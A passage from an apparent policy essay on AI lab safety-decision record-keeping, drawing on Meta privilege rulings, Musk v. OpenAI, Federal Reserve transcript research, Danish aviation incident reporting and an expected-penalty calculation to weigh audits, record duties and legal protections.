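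Federal judges in California have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January 2026, one held that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In June, a magistrate judge again protected an employee's messages with in-house lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

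The following month, the District of Columbia's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's order because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That is a demanding test, so the refusal doesn't mean the court agreed with her. The Chamber had asked the court to reverse the order, and its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* lists among its sources an article for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

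Under the June ruling, if Joan Mwale's first draft gave the test result and the final slide said only "slightly above target", an investigator could compare the two without reading any legal advice. That comparison is possible only if the lab keeps its drafts.

### Private notes in Musk v. OpenAI

Executives also write things that no company policy requires. Elon Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit. Over almost three weeks in spring 2026, the jury saw hundreds of private messages, journal entries and corporate documents, the Miami Herald reported. Some of the entries came from the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had written there about the company's future as a nonprofit. An editor at Semafor thought the embarrassing emails, texts and diary entries had left everybody worse off.

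OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors never decided whether his main accusation was true, so the journal caused embarrassment but did not establish that anyone was liable. Old documents could also have helped the defence, since the jury had to determine what Musk had known years earlier.

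An executive who followed the trial might well stop keeping a diary. That would be a modest loss for investigators, who would learn more from a formal record with the evidence attached than from an executive's private doubts. It would be worse if the executive also stopped keeping formal records. No public evidence shows that lab executives have changed their habits since the trial, but a decision to stop writing things down would probably leave little evidence.

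### How the Federal Reserve's debates changed

Court cases can show that people avoid leaving evidence, but not how much ordinary discussion changes when people know outsiders will read it. The Federal Reserve accidentally provided an unusually good test. Its Open Market Committee sets American interest rates, and staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. Members thought the staff erased the tapes, but in October 1993 they learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed future ones would be published too.

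Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tested this by comparing how the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery spoke in meetings in the four years before and after it. In the debate on interest rates, prepared speeches replaced some of the conversation. The average member made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, but spoke 30 per cent more words and used 45 per cent more numbers.

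These averages could mislead because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers had more of a reputation to build. A newcomer cut back on questions more than someone with 20 more years at the Fed did, and the difference was about half the old average. Newcomers also used less of the language that usually signalled dissent.

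But newcomers came better prepared. They cited more figures when discussing the economy, and their colleagues, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up the subjects they had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. Their measure of influence tracks topics of conversation, so it doesn't show that the committee set interest rates better.

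The economist Charles Calomiris (2020) is more pessimistic. He argues that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, presidents of the regional reserve banks cast 72 and governors cast four. Governors had cast 204 in the previous 37 years. The transcripts can't fully explain the drop, because the votes were already public. The governors also work in the same building as the chairman, and Greenspan used to visit each of them privately in the week before a meeting. Executives at a lab often share an office too, so they could also settle disagreements privately.

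Committee members' debates became stiffer even though they couldn't switch off the tape and faced no prosecution for what they said. A lab could avoid some of this stiffness by recording only the decision, the objections and the reasons. The lab would then depend on objectors to make sure their points were recorded.

### What happened when Denmark protected people who report

Danish aviation took the opposite approach and protected people who filed safety reports. In 1997 the aviation regulator had to release the contents of these reports under freedom of information law. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to slides by one of its directors (Christensen 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Air traffic controllers had reason to keep quiet, since reporting that two aircraft had come too close could amount to a confession.

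Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. Pilots, air traffic controllers and some other staff must now report certain incidents and can be fined if they don't, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains. In return, nobody can prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report they file within 72 hours. Revealing who filed a report is an offence. The protection doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or misuse of alcohol and drugs.

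Controllers filed 980 reports in the new system's first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. The new system covered many events that controllers hadn't previously reported, so this often-quoted comparison isn't like for like. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose roughly threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports of safety problems in flight rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

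These figures come from the organisations that ran the system. The law introduced a duty, secrecy and immunity together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The fall in 1998 suggests that secrecy mattered. Fear of punishment probably mattered too, because controllers' reports in the Netherlands fell by half after a prosecution, according to Julian Moxon of FlightGlobal.

More reports don't necessarily mean safer flights. The Danish regulator learned from them that most cases of private pilots straying onto runways happened at one airport with a complicated layout, and it ran a campaign to warn people. Christensen gives 23 such cases in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The later fall is encouraging, though it could partly reflect pilots losing interest in reporting.

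The Danish model would suit a lab's on-call engineer better than its chief executive. It protects people who admit mistakes, but Lindqvist knowingly took a risk. It also depends on hiding the reporter's name, and a decision record is useful only if it names the person who made the decision. A lab could use confidential reports for incidents and near misses, and named records for decisions to accept a risk.

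### When would it pay to keep the record?

An example with invented numbers can show why the timing of inspections matters so much. Suppose 2 per cent of releases lead to serious harm, and an officer has ignored a warning about one release. If harm follows, the officer expects to lose 60 units with a record and 15 without one, where the units are arbitrary and could be weeks of pay.

The officer's average loss per release is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 with a record and 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 without one. Leaving out the record therefore lowers the loss by 0.9, so keeping it is worthwhile for the officer only if the penalty for a missing record averages more than 0.9 per release.

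If investigators look for missing records only after harm, and find half of them, the chance of a penalty is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent per release. The penalty must then exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90, which is more than the officer would lose by keeping the record and taking the blame for the disaster. If an auditor checks every release and finds missing records at the same rate, the chance of a penalty rises to 50 per cent and the penalty need only exceed 1.8.

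| When someone looks for the record | Share of missing records discovered | Chance of a penalty per release | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after harm | Half | 1% | 90 |
| Only after harm | All | 2% | 45 |
| Audit of one release in ten | Half | 5% | 18 |
| Audit of every release | Half | 50% | 1.8 |

More frequent disasters wouldn't make inspections after harm any more effective. If ignored warnings led to harm 10 per cent of the time, investigators would look more often, but silence would also save the officer more, so the penalty would still have to exceed 90. If every release were audited, the same increase in harm would raise the required penalty from 1.8 to 9.

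The calculation assumes that the officer weighs only expected losses, pays the penalty personally on top of the other losses, and would ignore the warning whether or not they had to write it down. It also assumes that making a record takes no effort, that the auditor's visit doesn't alert prosecutors, and that a missing record doesn't help investigators prove anything else. Some of these assumptions are unrealistic. An officer who has to write down a reason may reconsider, and investigators who notice a missing record will usually look more closely.

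The assumed discovery rate is the weakest part. An auditor can easily spot a release with no record, but not a record that omits a warning someone gave by phone. If auditors caught only one such omission in 20, the penalty would have to exceed 18 even if they audited every release.

### Rules that punish silence

No one can be punished for failing to keep a record unless someone had a duty to make it. The American frontier laws impose no such duty. A legislature could add one in a sentence, but labs could get around it by defining "decision" narrowly, or by having the real argument first and then writing a tidy page for the file. A hostile government could also abuse the duty by demanding so many records that it could always find one missing at a company it disliked.

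An adverse inference takes a court very little effort to apply, but under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge can impose one only if a party intended to deprive the other side of information it should have preserved for the lawsuit. The rule covers Google's deleted chats but not a conversation that Lindqvist never wrote down. A law that required decision records could let courts also draw the inference when a required record was never written.

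That would be unfair to someone whose record disappeared by accident. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost almost a year of Chairman Gary Gensler's text messages after its technology staff wiped his phone. An inference could also hurt the wrong person. If a lab lost the page that showed Mwale had reported the failed test, a jury might hold its absence against her. Courts should therefore draw the inference only against whoever was responsible for keeping the record.

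Besides requiring certificates, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, hide or falsify a record to obstruct a federal investigation. The offence applies even before an investigation begins, if the person has one in mind. But this provision doesn't generally require anyone to create a record, and it may make writing a misleading record riskier than writing none. In *United States v. Moyer* (2012), an appeals court upheld a Pennsylvania police chief's conviction for falsifying a report by leaving out important facts. An executive who knew about that case might prefer to write nothing.

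A company can stay within this law by choosing a short deletion schedule long before trouble starts. Prosecutors have also stretched the law, using it against a fisherman who had undersized grouper thrown overboard after an inspection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a fish wasn't the kind of object Congress had meant.

Financial regulators have had more success with a simpler rule, which requires American brokers to keep their business communications. A regulator can penalize a firm for a missing message without proving what it contained or why it is missing. Between late 2021 and early 2025, regulators imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp. Morgan Stanley reportedly passed some of the cost on to individual employees, in a few cases more than $1 million each.

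A similar rule could require labs to keep messages about safety decisions on company systems. Staff could still talk in person, and storing everything would be expensive for a small lab. More seriously, a lab could use the rule as an excuse to search employees' phones for contact with journalists or regulators. The law would need to exempt whistleblowers and forbid searches aimed at finding them.

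Routine audit does best in the calculation because it doesn't wait for a disaster. The outside auditors that labs have agreed to hire could do the audits, provided they also asked people like Strand about warnings that nobody wrote down. Labs could undermine this by choosing lenient auditors, coaching staff or shrinking the official list of releases. Auditors could overreach by reporting trivial gaps to justify their fees. If they passed every record straight to prosecutors, they would increase the fear that makes people stop writing things down.

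### Making it safer to be candid

Lawmakers could also make keeping a record less risky by giving an officer a defence if a page written before the decision listed the evidence fairly, answered each warning and gave a reason a sensible person could accept. In the calculation, if the defence cut the officer's expected loss with a record from 60 to 30, the penalty needed would fall from 90 to 30 under inspection after harm, and from 1.8 to 0.6 under full audit. If it cut the loss to 15 or less, the officer would gain nothing by keeping no record.

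An officer who ignored a serious warning shouldn't get much relief, so a good defence would mainly help careful officers. If careful officers then kept records almost every time, a missing record would look more suspicious. But the defence would also create demand for convincing reasons, which lawyers could write weeks after the decision. A court should refuse the defence if the officer hid evidence, left out an objection or wrote the record afterwards. The defence should never protect the company from having to compensate victims.

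The last remedy is to keep some candid analysis out of court. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send analyses of medical errors to specialist safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't use those analyses. They can still use the patient's medical record. Hospitals have tried to extend the protection to reports that state law already required, and Florida's Supreme Court rejected one such attempt in 2017.

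The equivalent for a lab would protect an engineer's frank account of why a filter failed, but not the test result, the warning or the signed decision. A lab could abuse this by labeling every embarrassing document "safety analysis", much as some Google employees misused privilege. To prevent that, the law could require the lab to file the underlying facts separately before claiming protection. The protection should also end if the lab makes a public claim about safety that its own analysis contradicts.
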